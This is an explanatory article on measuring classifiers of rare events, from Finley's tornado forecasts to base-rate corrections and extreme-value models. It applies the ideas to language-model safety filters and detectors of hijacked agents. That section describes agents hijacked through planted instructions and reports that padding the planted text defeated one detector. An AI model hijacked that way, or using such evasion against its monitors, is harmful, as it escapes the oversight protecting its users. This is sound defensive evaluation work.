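# Measuring classifiers of rare events when the base rate is very low

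## The table of hits and misses, and two ways an event can become rarer

A binary classifier flags some cases as instances of an event and lets the rest pass. A weather service might use one to issue tornado warnings, a hospital to screen patients for a disease, and a company to filter the outputs of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) for instructions on building weapons. Evaluators grade a classifier by comparing its flags with what happened and counting the cases where the two agree.

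The base rate, written p, is the share of all cases in which the event occurs; doctors call it prevalence. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) cites 5% as the base rate below which forecasters treat an event as rare. Classifiers of such events are awkward to grade because non-events make up almost all of the data, so a score that weights every case equally mostly reflects how the classifier handles non-events. Scores that seem to measure the same thing can also differ widely. In an 1884 argument about tornadoes, the same forecasts came out as 97% right by one score and 23% right by another. That argument gave weather forecasters several of the measures they still use.

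### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experimental forecasting program for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs how it worked. Finley used the weather maps drawn at seven in the morning and three in the afternoon, and declared conditions in a district either favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He counted a tornado as having occurred only if the path of at least one funnel cloud lay clearly within the district during that period. Pooled over March, April and May, his 2,803 forecasts fall into four cells:

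| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 hits (a) | 72 false alarms (b) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 misses (c) | 2,680 correct rejections (d) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 (n) |

Meteorologists call this a contingency table, and people in machine learning call it a confusion matrix. The base rate is 51/2,803, or 1.8%.

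Finley reported the percentage of his forecasts that had proved correct, which is now called accuracy, (a + d)/n, and was 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal with *Finley's Tornado Predictions*. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the opening of the paper, which is friendly to Finley but undermines his arithmetic. Gilbert pointed out that a person who predicted "no tornado" every time would have done better, with 2,752 correct forecasts out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

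Compared with never forecasting a tornado, Finley gained 28 correct forecasts from his hits and lost 72 through his false alarms, a net loss of 44. In general, a classifier beats the never-flag rule on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are right, which is very hard to achieve when the event is rare. The requirement is also perverse, since most people would accept several false tornado warnings to get one true one.

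Finley's tornado forecasts were much better than chance, although their accuracy doesn't show it. If he had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 of them would have come true on average (100 × 51/2,803). Instead 28 did, which Ebert and Milne note is about fifteen times as many.

### The measures and their names

The other common measures leave out some cells of the table, or weigh them against each other differently.

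The **hit rate**, H = a/(a + c), is the share of events that the classifier flagged. Finley forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, so H = 0.549. The **false-alarm rate**, F = b/(b + d), is the share of non-events that it flagged. Finley forecast a tornado in 72 of 2,752 non-events, so F = 0.026. Both rates group cases by what actually happened, then measure how often the forecaster predicted an event.

**Precision**, a/(a + b), is the fraction of flags that are correct. Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 28 came true, so his precision was 0.28. The other 72 were false alarms, but his false-alarm rate was only 0.026 because that rate is a fraction of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, not of the 100 forecasts. Meteorologists also use a "false alarm *ratio*", which is easily confused with the false-alarm rate but equals one minus precision, or 0.72 for Finley.

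The **frequency bias**, B = (a + b)/(a + c), is the number of flags divided by the number of events. Finley forecast 100 tornadoes and observers reported 51, so B = 1.96. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, suspects that the thin network of observers explains most of the excess. Finley admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the districts. Some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody saw, so every measure computed from the table is uncertain too.

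The **critical success index**, CSI = a/(a + b + c), is the number of hits divided by the number of cases in which an event was forecast, occurred, or both. For Finley it is 28/123, or 0.228. Gilbert proposed this measure in 1884 as the "ratio of verification", but wrote, in a passage that Murphy quotes, that it "falls far short of a just measure of success in scientific forecasting", because its value rises and falls with the frequency of the event being forecast. He showed this by treating the absence of a tornado as the event and scoring Finley's "no tornado" forecasts, which raised the score to 0.966. Gilbert later devised a second measure, which subtracts the hits expected by chance and gives Finley 0.216.

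Later meteorologists seem to have forgotten where the first measure came from. Palmer and Allen reintroduced it in 1949 as the "threat score", because correct rejections far outnumbered the other outcomes in their rainfall forecasts. Donaldson and colleagues did so again in 1975, for severe storms, as the critical success index (CSI). Other fields call it the Jaccard coefficient. The F1 score, popular in machine learning, is 2a/(2a + b + c), which equals 2·CSI/(1 + CSI), so F1 and CSI always rank classifiers in the same order.

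Leaving out d is practical because d is sometimes unknown. Glahn (2005) points out in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future* that tornado warnings yield only a partial table until somebody decides which of the countless possible "no" cases to count. But a score that ignores d depends strongly on the base rate, as Stephenson, Casati and Wilson (2004) state in *Verification of Rare Extreme Events*.

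The **odds ratio**, OR = ad/(bc), uses all four cells. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. When a tornado occurred, the odds that Finley had forecast one were 28 to 23, or 1.22. When no tornado occurred, the odds that he had forecast one were 72 to 2,680, or 0.027. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 45.3. A forecaster whose forecasts were unrelated to the weather would score 1. The odds that one of Finley's tornado forecasts would be a hit and not a false alarm were 28 to 72, so it was more likely to be wrong than right. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, mistakes the odds ratio for these odds and gives them as about 45 to 1.

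| Measure | Formula | Finley | Name in machine learning | Name in weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a + d)/n | 0.966 | accuracy | proportion correct |
| Hit rate (H) | a/(a + c) | 0.549 | recall, sensitivity, true positive rate | hit rate, probability of detection |
| False-alarm rate (F) | b/(b + d) | 0.026 | false positive rate | false alarm rate, probability of false detection |
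| Precision | a/(a + b) | 0.280 | precision | success ratio, frequency of hits |
| Critical success index (CSI) | a/(a + b + c) | 0.228 | Jaccard coefficient | critical success index, threat score |
| Odds ratio (OR) | ad/(bc) | 45.3 | odds ratio | odds ratio |
| Frequency bias (B) | (a + b)/(a + c) | 1.96 | no standard name | bias, frequency bias |

Even these names are not used consistently. Ebert and Milne observe that some writers use "hit rate" to mean accuracy, which would make Finley's hit rate 0.966 instead of 0.549.

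### A changed mix of cases

An event can become rarer in two different ways. If it becomes ten times rarer, we can't tell how a classifier's scores will change without knowing which way it happened.

One way an event can become rarer is for the mix of cases to include fewer events, while the event's definition and the classifier's settings stay the same. For example, a clinic may use a blood test on patients of whom one in ten has a disease, and a public health service may then use the same test on a population in which one person in a thousand has it. If the disease looks the same in both groups, the test picks up the same share of the sick (H) and wrongly flags the same share of the healthy (F).

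The same situation arises with harmful outputs whenever a developer tests a filter on a convenient sample. Suppose half the responses in the test set contain weapons instructions, but only one in ten thousand does in real use. If the harmful and harmless responses in real use each resemble their counterparts in the test set, H and F stay the same, but precision can fall sharply.

Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give the clearest account of which measures are unaffected by such a change. They treat the two columns of the table as separate samples, one of events and one of non-events. The number of cases in each column does not depend on the classifier and should not affect its grade. The proportion of hits in the event column is H, and the proportion of false alarms in the non-event column is F, however many cases each column contains. A measure that does not depend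 on the column sizes must therefore be a function of H and F alone, which is the definition of a **base-rate independent** measure. Ferro and Stephenson trace the idea to the statistician Yule, who in 1912 asked for measures "unaffected by selection", and find it again under other names in Woodcock (1976) and Swets (1988).

The odds ratio passes, since

OR = H(1 − F) / [F(1 − H)].

The CSI does not. If one writes the cells as a = Hpn, b = F(1 − p)n and c = (1 − H)pn, the sample size n cancels but the base rate remains:

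CSI = Hp / [p + F(1 − p)].

Ferro and Stephenson illustrate the difference with an invented forecasting system that has H = 0.55 and F = 0.05 in two periods of 1,000 forecasts each. The first period contains 100 events and the second 300. The odds ratio is 23.2 in both, but the CSI rises from 0.38 to 0.49 even though the system has not improved.

All of this assumes that only the mix of events and non-events changes, while the events remain the same kind of events and the non-events the same kind of non-events. That assumption has to be defended each time. Ferro and Stephenson give the example of a forecasting system that moves from summer to winter. If different physical processes dominate in the two seasons, the base rate may change, and H and F may change with it. Hazen, a contemporary of Finley, made a similar complaint in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887). He objected to lumping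 together districts with one tornado a year and districts with thirty, partly because conditions that would almost always produce a tornado in the Mississippi valley would not do so east of the Alleghenies. Similarly, the harmful responses in a language-model filter's test set may come from prompts that testers wrote, while those in real use come from people with different habits and aims.

### A changed definition of the event

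The other way an event can become rarer is for the evaluator to raise the threshold for what counts as one. Many events are defined by a threshold on a continuous scale. *Definitions of Threat Score, Equitable Threat Score and Bias Score*, from the US weather agency NOAA, defines a hit in its table as an occasion when the forecast and observed rainfall both reach a chosen threshold. The severity threshold is the level of seriousness a case must reach to count as an event. If an evaluator raises it from one millimetre of rain to twenty, the event becomes much rarer even though the weather hasn't changed, because only downpours now count as events and the showers that used to count are non-events.

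This example of the harmful-output version uses invented numbers. Reviewers score 10,000 responses for harm from 0 to 10, and a response counts as an event if it scores 5 or more. Of the 100 events, 80 score from 5 to 8 and 20 score 9 or 10. The filter flags 40 of the 80, 18 of the 20, and 99 of the 9,900 non-events. So H = 0.58, F = 0.01 and the odds ratio is about 137.

Now the evaluator decides to count only scores of 9 or 10 as events. The base rate drops from 1% to 0.2%. The filter caught 18 of the 20 remaining events, so H rises to 0.90. The 40 flagged responses of middling harm were hits before and are now false alarms, which raises F to 0.014. The odds ratio is about 637. The filter and its flags have not changed. If the most harmful responses had also been the best disguised, H would have fallen instead.

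This is why a base-rate-independent measure can still change when an event becomes rarer. Changing only the number of cases in each column does not affect the measure, but changing which cases are in the columns can. The odds ratio depends on H and F, both of which have changed here.

Often the classifier changes as well. Ferro and Stephenson examine 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts by the Met Office, the British weather service, for Eskdalemuir in Scotland between 1998 and 2003. They raise the thresholds for the forecast and the observation together, so a forecast must predict heavier rain to count as a flag. In effect, they assess a new forecasting system on a new population of events at each threshold, and they see no reason to expect equal skill across thresholds. In their data, H and F both fall towards zero as the threshold rises, while the odds ratio grows towards infinity.

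The hit rate H decays as events become rarer, even though it is by definition independent of the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson say that forecasters often mistakenly attribute the decay to base-rate dependence. Their explanation is that good performance is intrinsically harder to maintain as events become more extreme. They add that a hit rate could in theory stay above zero however rare the event becomes, and they leave open why forecasting systems typically fail to achieve this.

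## Restating a test result at the base rate of deployment

If a test set differs from real use only in its mix of cases, a developer can recalculate the test result for real use from an estimate of the base rate p. That estimate usually comes from a sample of real traffic.

Out of n cases, the classifier flags pHn events and (1 − p)Fn non-events, which gives:

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

The CSI formula from the previous section differs only in having p where this denominator has pH:

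CSI = pH / [p + (1 − p)F].

Take a filter that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so that H = 0.9 and F = 0.01. Out of a million responses, it would produce the following at four base rates:

| Base rate (p) | Harmful responses | Hits | False alarms | Precision | CSI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 891 |
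| 0.01 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 891 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 891 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 891 |

When half the responses are harmful, nearly every flagged response is harmful. When one in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer reads about eleven harmless flagged responses for each harmful one, and when one in a hundred thousand is harmful, about 1,100. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) has an example with the same detection rate (90%) and false positive rate (1%) for a defence against deepfake calls. Among 100,000 calls, of which 100 are attacks, the defence would stop 90 attacks and interrupt 999 legitimate calls.

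Once p is far below F, the term (1 − p)F makes up nearly all of both denominators, and precision and CSI both come to about pH/F. From there on, an event that becomes ten times rarer takes both measures down by a factor of ten. Mbizvo and Larner (2024), in *On the Dependence of the Critical Success Index (CSI) on Prevalence*, give the exact link between the two:

CSI = 1 / (1/precision + 1/H − 1).

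With H = 0.9, the last two terms add up to 0.11, which matters when 1/precision is close to 1 but hardly matters when it is close to 1,000. For a dementia screening test with H = 0.912 and F = 0.293, Mbizvo and Larner calculate a precision of 0.966 and a CSI of 0.883 at a base rate of 90%. At a base rate of 10%, they calculate a precision of 0.257 and a CSI of 0.251.

Another of their calculations keeps both H and the share of flagged patients fixed as the base rate changes. It produces CSI values as high as 4.58, although the CSI can't exceed 1. If 90% of patients have a disease, a test that flags only 10% of patients cannot catch 91% of the cases. When H and F stay fixed, the share of flagged patients must change with the base rate.

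It is often easier to work with odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (H/F) × p/(1 − p).

The odds that a flagged case is an event equal the odds for any case times H/F, which doctors call the likelihood ratio. This ratio is 90 for the filter in the table, so at a base rate of one in a hundred thousand, the odds that a flagged case is an event are still below one in a thousand.

Half of the flags are right when hits and false alarms are equally common, or pH = (1 − p)F. For a rare event, F therefore has to be about pH. With H = 0.9, F must be about 0.0009 at a base rate of one in a thousand, and about nine false alarms per million harmless responses at a base rate of one in a hundred thousand. Raising H hardly helps. At p = 0.001 and F = 0.01, raising H from 0.9 to 1 lifts precision from 0.083 to 0.091, while keeping H at 0.9 and cutting F to 0.001 lifts it to 0.47. Whether a precision of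 one half is necessary depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Ho and colleagues note that more false alarms may be justified when a flag leads to a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks routine calls.

### What a constant odds ratio leaves out

The odds ratio is 891 in every row of the table because it depends only on H and F. It is therefore the same whether 99% of a filter's flags are right or only 0.1% are.

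Computing the odds ratio along the rows of the contingency table, as (a/b)/(c/d), shows why. The ratio is then the odds that a flagged case is an event, divided by the odds that an unflagged case is an event. At p = 0.01, those odds are about 0.91 and 0.001. At p = 0.00001, they are about 0.0009 and 0.000001. Both are about a thousand times smaller, so their ratio is unchanged. The odds ratio therefore measures how much higher the odds of harm are for flagged responses than for unflagged ones. A reviewer reading the flagged responses needs to know how many of them are harmful, which requires the base rate.

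The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC, is the most common summary of a classifier that produces a score, and it has the same problem. The ROC curve plots H against F for every possible flagging threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and one no better than chance has an area of 0.5. The curve depends only on H and F, so the area stays the same as the event becomes rarer.

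AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. At p = 0.001, a precision of one half requires an F below 0.001, which leaves only the leftmost thousandth of the plot. That strip can contribute at most 0.001 to the area, so two classifiers can have almost the same AUROC and still perform very differently within the strip.

This problem arises with early warning scores, which hospitals use to spot patients who are about to deteriorate. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* compares two hypothetical scores, both with H = 0.99, one with F = 0.01 and the other with F = 0.04. By the formula above, their precisions at a base rate of 2% are 0.67 and 0.34. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that the main validation studies of tools for assessing defendants before trial typically report the area under the curve and rarely the precision at the threshold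 in use.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

The most detailed recent evidence on how far the two can diverge comes from computer security. A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an agent's completed session.

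Abbasi and colleagues use AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions, for most of their tests on rare attacks. The test pool contains 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. One detector is a logistic regression whose inputs are the tools the agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as session length. They set its flagging threshold at the level that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data.

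This detector has an AUROC of 0.879, which many readers would consider good. On the test pool, H is 0.771 and F is 0.192, so about 80% of its flags are correct when half of the sessions are hijacked. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, precision drops to 0.076, and an analyst would get about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which 15 would be real. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision is 0.004.

A second comparison in the paper shows that the AUROC can also be a poor guide to choosing between two detectors. AlignmentCheck is a monitor that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, once with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.930 and 0.934. But under the monitor's own rule for raising an alert, the Llama version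 flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version 3.8%, with similar hit rates. At a 2% base rate, that gives a precision of 0.096 for the Llama version and 0.320 for the Claude version. The Claude figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.59, because only 392 harmless sessions were available.

Few published evaluations would reveal such a gap. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven of them and found that none varied the share of attacks or anomalies in the test set. In the test sets that contained both classes, that share was between 16% and 86%.

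### Published precision at a stated base rate

Some evaluators now do the conversion themselves. *StepShield* (2026) compares detectors of rogue agents at a base rate of 8.1%. A language-model judge that catches 95.4% of rogue agents and flags 5.6% of harmless ones has a precision of about 0.60. A rule-based guard catches 86% of rogue agents but also flags 78% of harmless ones, so its precision is 0.089, barely above the 0.081 expected from flagging agents at random.

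The 8.1% base rate that *StepShield* calls realistic is only the share of rogue agents in the test set. A reader who expects a different base rate can convert the result with the odds formula, without knowing H and F, by dividing the odds that a flag is correct by the odds of an event in the test set and multiplying by the odds of an event at the expected base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the judge's precision falls from 0.60 to about 0.017.

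*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict that a plan will end in an unethical act when they see only its opening steps, each innocent in isolation. It calculates precision at a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious requests among real users' queries. The paper describes this rate as only a stand-in for how often models misbehave, for which it has no direct figure.

At that rate, Gemma3-27B misses 14% of the unethical plans, but its precision is only 0.35. The open model gpt-oss-120B has a precision of 0.90 but misses 62%. None of the seven models both missed at most a quarter of the unethical plans and reached a precision of 0.7, which the designers consider a lenient standard.

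For GPT-5.4, *PreAct-Bench* reports a precision of exactly 1.000. The formula gives that value only if F is zero, meaning the model raised no false alarms in the test. With F = 0, precision would be 1 at any base rate, even one in a billion, but a finite test set is not enough evidence for that claim.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audits a commercial filter for fraud and bullying. The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the study. On English messages about payment fraud, the filter caught 84.9% of the harmful cases (H) and flagged none of the harmless ones (F). Tuzhykov calculates a cautious precision from the lower end of the 95% interval for H (77.4%) and the upper end for F (3.2%). At a base rate of 1%, this gives 19.5%, compared with 100% from the naive calculation. The true precision could lie anywhere between the two, and only a larger sample of harmless messages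 would narrow the range.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for false citations in research papers. If 2% of citations are false, GPT-5.1's precision is 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags are wrong. Even the best tool raises four or five false alarms per correct flag at base rates of 1% to 2%. *HALLMARK* also argues that measures that ignore the base rate are good enough for ranking tools. At any given base rate, precision depends only on H/F, so the tool with the highest H/F has the highest precision whether 2% or half of the citations are false. But a publisher can't judge from that ranking whether even the best tool is worth using.

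Evaluators can also avoid the conversion by building a test set in which harm is already uncommon. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses 6,998 prompt-response pairs, of which 3.56% are harmful. Existing safety classifiers had precision between 0.05 and 0.50 on this set. After further training on similar data, precision rose to between 0.46 and 0.49 for classifiers that saw only the prompt, and to between 0.58 and 0.64 for those that also saw the response. The drawback is that the set contains only about 250 harmful pairs, and a set of the same size would contain only seven at a base rate of 0.1%.

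### Hit rates at a low false-alarm rate

Precision on rare events depends so heavily on F that it is more useful to know how many events a classifier catches when its threshold is strict enough to keep F low than to know its overall accuracy. Two classifiers can rank in one order on this measure and in the opposite order on accuracy. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label text as safe or unsafe, and ran it both with and without written reasoning before the verdict.

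Reasoning made the classifier more accurate overall, but at the default threshold the reasoning version flagged an average of 15.3% of safe texts across nine test sets. When Chegini and colleagues tightened the threshold until each version flagged at most 1% of safe texts, the reasoning version caught 13.8% of unsafe texts and the version without reasoning caught 40.0%. At a base rate of 1%, precision would be about 0.12 with reasoning and 0.29 without it.

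They trace the loss to overconfidence. As the model reasons, its scores move towards 0 or 1, even when it is wrong. In one example, the model gave a safe text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. Once false alarms have the same extreme scores as hits, no threshold can separate the two.

The pattern has exceptions. On a set of questions about Covid-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had to spot answers that their source didn't support. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 70.6% of them with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from both modes raised this to 79.2%, and over the hallucination test sets as a whole, the average roughly matched or beat the better mode. For rare events, evaluators have to measure H at the false-alarm rate they intend to use, because a gain in accuracy may come entirely from thresholds that are too loose.

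### Whether H and F carry over

All these conversions assume that H and F are the same in deployment as in the test set. Doctors have long known that this assumption can fail. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed where a disease is common will typically have a lower H and a lower F where the disease is rare. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* attributes such differences to the people tested, because H depends on how severe the disease is among those who have it, and F on which other conditions are present in patients without the disease. A lower H reduces precision and a lower F raises it, so the formula may overestimate or underestimate precision.

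For a rare event, the choice of non-events matters most. F is an average over the different kinds of harmless case, weighted by how common each kind is. The harmless sessions in AgentDrift include 600 ordinary ones and 225 "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard ones, and the weighted average is the 19.2% from before:

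F = 0.73 × 0.118 + 0.27 × 0.387 ≈ 0.19.

At a 2% base rate, this mixture gives a precision of 0.076. Precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary sessions and 0.039 with only hard ones. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix of negatives matters as much as the base rate. That is fair if the base rate is uncertain by a factor of two or three, since halving it to 1% lowers precision to 0.039, the same as using only hard sessions. But the conclusion is too strong if the base rate might be 0.1%, where precision is nineteen times lower than at 2%.

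A test set can make F look better or worse than it would be on typical traffic. Ho and colleagues warn that deliberately difficult harmless cases may make it look worse. Tuzhykov's results are consistent with this. The filter flagged 5.8% of the harmless messages he made by minimally editing harmful ones, but none of 99 unrelated everyday messages.

Easy harmless prompts in a test set make the estimated precision too high. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a detector built on a Llama model wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts on average over seven benchmarks. It flagged no programming or mathematics problems, but 5.3% of the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. If real users' requests look more like Alpaca than like school mathematics, precision on a very rare harm would be less than a quarter of the precision calculated from the average.

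The choice of positives affects H in the same way. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, Meta's content filter, caught 85% of a curated set of violations but 54% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo, at nearly the same false-alarm rate (9% and 10%). Tuzhykov found that the commercial filter caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but 63.6% of reports by third parties. The filter also caught 93.6% of the harmful test messages written by Claude but only 67.9% of those written by Qwen, a model not used for the main set. Qwen wrote only 28 harmful messages, but the gap suggests that a hit rate on synthetic text depends partly on which model wrote it.

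Traffic can also change after the test. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names to imitate an agent with unfamiliar tools, the logistic regression's false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. When they moved it from AgentDrift to AgentDojo, it flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of harmless ones. With H and F nearly equal, a flag carries almost no information, and precision is about the base rate, 0.02 instead of the predicted 0.076. Attackers may adapt too. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the detector's hit rate from 77.1% to 3.3%, although the researchers didn't check whether the padded attacks still worked on the agent.

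F is easier to check on real traffic than H. When events are rare and F is not tiny, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the share of traffic that the classifier flags, q, is close to F. Precision equals pH/q, and since H is at most 1, precision can't exceed p/q. If one in a hundred thousand responses is harmful and a filter flags 1% of responses, its precision is at most 0.001, whatever its results on the test set. H is much harder to check because real traffic contains few events and the missed ones are among the cases that nobody reviews.

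## How the metrics change when the event is defined as more severe

The conversion formulas no longer apply once an evaluator raises the severity threshold, because H and F change along with the base rate. To predict the scores for the rarer event, the evaluator needs a model of how H changes.

### A model with two constants

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, offer a simple model for the limit in which the base rate p shrinks towards zero:

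H ≈ κp^(1/η − 1).

A further assumption is that the frequency bias B approaches a finite, nonzero constant β. The number of flags then shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of events, which in practice means raising the flagging threshold whenever the severity threshold goes up. If B is exactly 1, the classifier is **recalibrated**, meaning it flags as many cases as there are events, so its precision equals its hit rate.

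The tail exponent η (eta) determines how quickly H falls. When events become ten times rarer, H shrinks by a factor of 10^(1/η − 1). A classifier that flags a random share Bp of all cases catches the same share of the events, so H = Bp and falls tenfold whenever p does, which corresponds to η = 1/2. With η between 1/2 and 1, H still falls towards zero but more slowly than p, so the classifier does better than chance. With η = 1, the factor is 1 and H levels off at κ however rare the event becomes. An η below 1/2 means that the classifier does worse than chance on the most severe events.

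The scale constant κ (kappa) multiplies the hit rate H by the same amount at every base rate p. A larger κ can make a classifier better for moderately rare events, but the classifier with the larger η is better for very rare ones. Suppose one recalibrated classifier has κ = 1 and η = 2/3, and another has κ = 0.5 and η = 0.8. At a base rate of 10%, the first has the higher hit rate, 0.32 against 0.28. The second has the higher hit rate when p is below about 6%, and at a base rate of one in ten thousand it catches 5% of events while the first catches 1%.

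Flagging more cases than there are events changes κ but not η. Under conditions that Ferro and Stephenson take from earlier work on joint tails, multiplying the number of flags by β multiplies H by β^(1/(2η)). With η = 0.825, doubling the number of flags raises H by about 52% and lowers precision by about 24%. H still falls at the same rate as the event is defined as more severe.

The formula comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values of a quantity. Ferro derives it in *Verifying deterministic forecasts of extreme events* from a result that Ledford and Tawn published in 1996. Each case has a forecast value X and an observed value Y, such as predicted and measured rainfall. The forecaster sets a threshold for X and another for Y so that each value exceeds its threshold with probability p.

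Ferro first puts both quantities on a common scale. Each forecast gets the value −log s, where s is the share of cases with a forecast at least as high, and the observations are converted in the same way. On this scale each quantity exceeds −log p with probability p. A hit occurs when both exceed it, that is, when the smaller of the two does. The smaller value exceeds a level z with probability e^(−z) if forecast and observation always agree, and with probability e^(−2z) if they are unrelated. Ledford and Tawn's result covers the cases in between, where the probability falls roughly as e^(−z/η). Setting z = −log p gives a joint probability of κp^(1/η), and dividing by p gives the hit rate.

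The derivation allows for an extra factor that changes slowly with z, and the model replaces it with the constant κ. CAWCR's *Verif rare events*, in which Ferro summarises the method, calls the conditions on the joint distribution mild but warns that the formula holds only for small p.

### The limits of H, CSI and the odds ratio

The base rate, hit rate and frequency bias determine the whole contingency table. Out of n cases there are npH hits, np(B − H) false alarms and np(1 − H) misses, and the rest are correct rejections. Putting these counts into the definitions gives:

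CSI = H / (1 + B − H)

OR = H[1 − p(1 + B − H)] / [p(1 − H)(B − H)].

The base rate p cancels out of the CSI, so if the frequency bias B stays constant, the CSI changes only when the hit rate H does. The odds ratio still has p in its denominator, so it changes with the base rate even when B and H are constant.

For a classifier with η between 1/2 and 1, H tends to zero as p shrinks. The CSI approaches H/(1 + β), so it also tends to zero. In the odds ratio, the terms 1 − H and B − H approach 1 and β, and the square bracket approaches 1, which leaves H/(βp). Because p falls faster than H, the odds ratio grows without bound.

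With η = 1/2, H falls in proportion to p and the odds ratio tends to κ/β, which is 1 for random flagging. With η = 1, H tends to κ and the CSI to κ/(1 + β − κ), while the odds ratio again grows without bound, now in proportion to 1/p. *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes* (Legrand, Naveau and Oesting, 2021) derives the same limit for the CSI without assuming a particular formula for H.

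| Tail exponent | How H changes | Limit of H | Limit of CSI | Limit of OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η below 1/2 | falls faster than p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| η = 1/2 (includes random flagging) | falls as fast as p | 0 | 0 | κ/β |
| η between 1/2 and 1 | falls more slowly than p | 0 | 0 | infinity |
| η = 1, with errors remaining | levels off | κ | κ/(1 + β − κ) | infinity |

Accuracy tends to 1 in every row, including for random flagging. Of the scores Stephenson and colleagues examined, only the odds ratio has a limit that distinguishes better-than-chance classifiers from random ones when η is below 1. That limit is infinite for all of these better-than-chance classifiers, so it cannot be used to rank them.

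For a worked example, take a recalibrated classifier with κ = 1 and 1/η − 1 = 0.21, which makes η about 0.83:

| Base rate (p) | H | CSI | OR | Hits as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 36 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 97 | 38 |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.078 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.000001 | 0.055 | 0.028 | 62,000 | 55,000 |

The last column shows why the metrics disagree. At a base rate of 1%, a million cases contain 10,000 events. The classifier's 10,000 flags catch about 3,800 of them, while 10,000 random flags would catch 100 on average. At a base rate of one in ten thousand, a million cases contain 100 events. The classifier's 100 flags catch about 14 of them, while 100 random flags would catch 0.01 on average. H and the CSI fall because the classifier misses a growing share of the events. The odds ratio rises because, for very rare events, it is close to the number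 of hits divided by the number expected by chance, and the number expected by chance falls much faster.

In *Verification of Extreme Weather*, Stephenson and Ferro ask whether scores that fall toward zero mean that extreme events are harder to forecast than small ones. This classifier catches a smaller share of the extreme events, so in that sense they are harder. But its advantage over random flagging is greatest for the rarest events.

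### Rainfall at Eskdalemuir

The exponent of 0.21 comes from real forecasts. Stephenson and colleagues tested their model on the 6,266 Eskdalemuir rainfall forecasts that Ferro and Stephenson later reused. The test compared the Met Office's weather model with two simpler methods, persistence and random forecasts. Persistence forecasts repeat the rainfall of the previous six hours, and gaps in the record left 6,113 of them. The scores for random forecasts were calculated as those expected if forecasts and observations were unrelated.

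The raw forecasts needed recalibrating because the model predicted no rain in only 2,316 of the periods, while the gauge recorded none in 3,084. Stephenson and colleagues therefore ranked the forecasts and the observations separately and defined an event by its rank instead of a fixed number of millimetres. At a base rate of 10%, for example, the wettest tenth of forecasts counted as flags, and the wettest tenth of observations, those above about 5 millimetres in six hours, counted as events.

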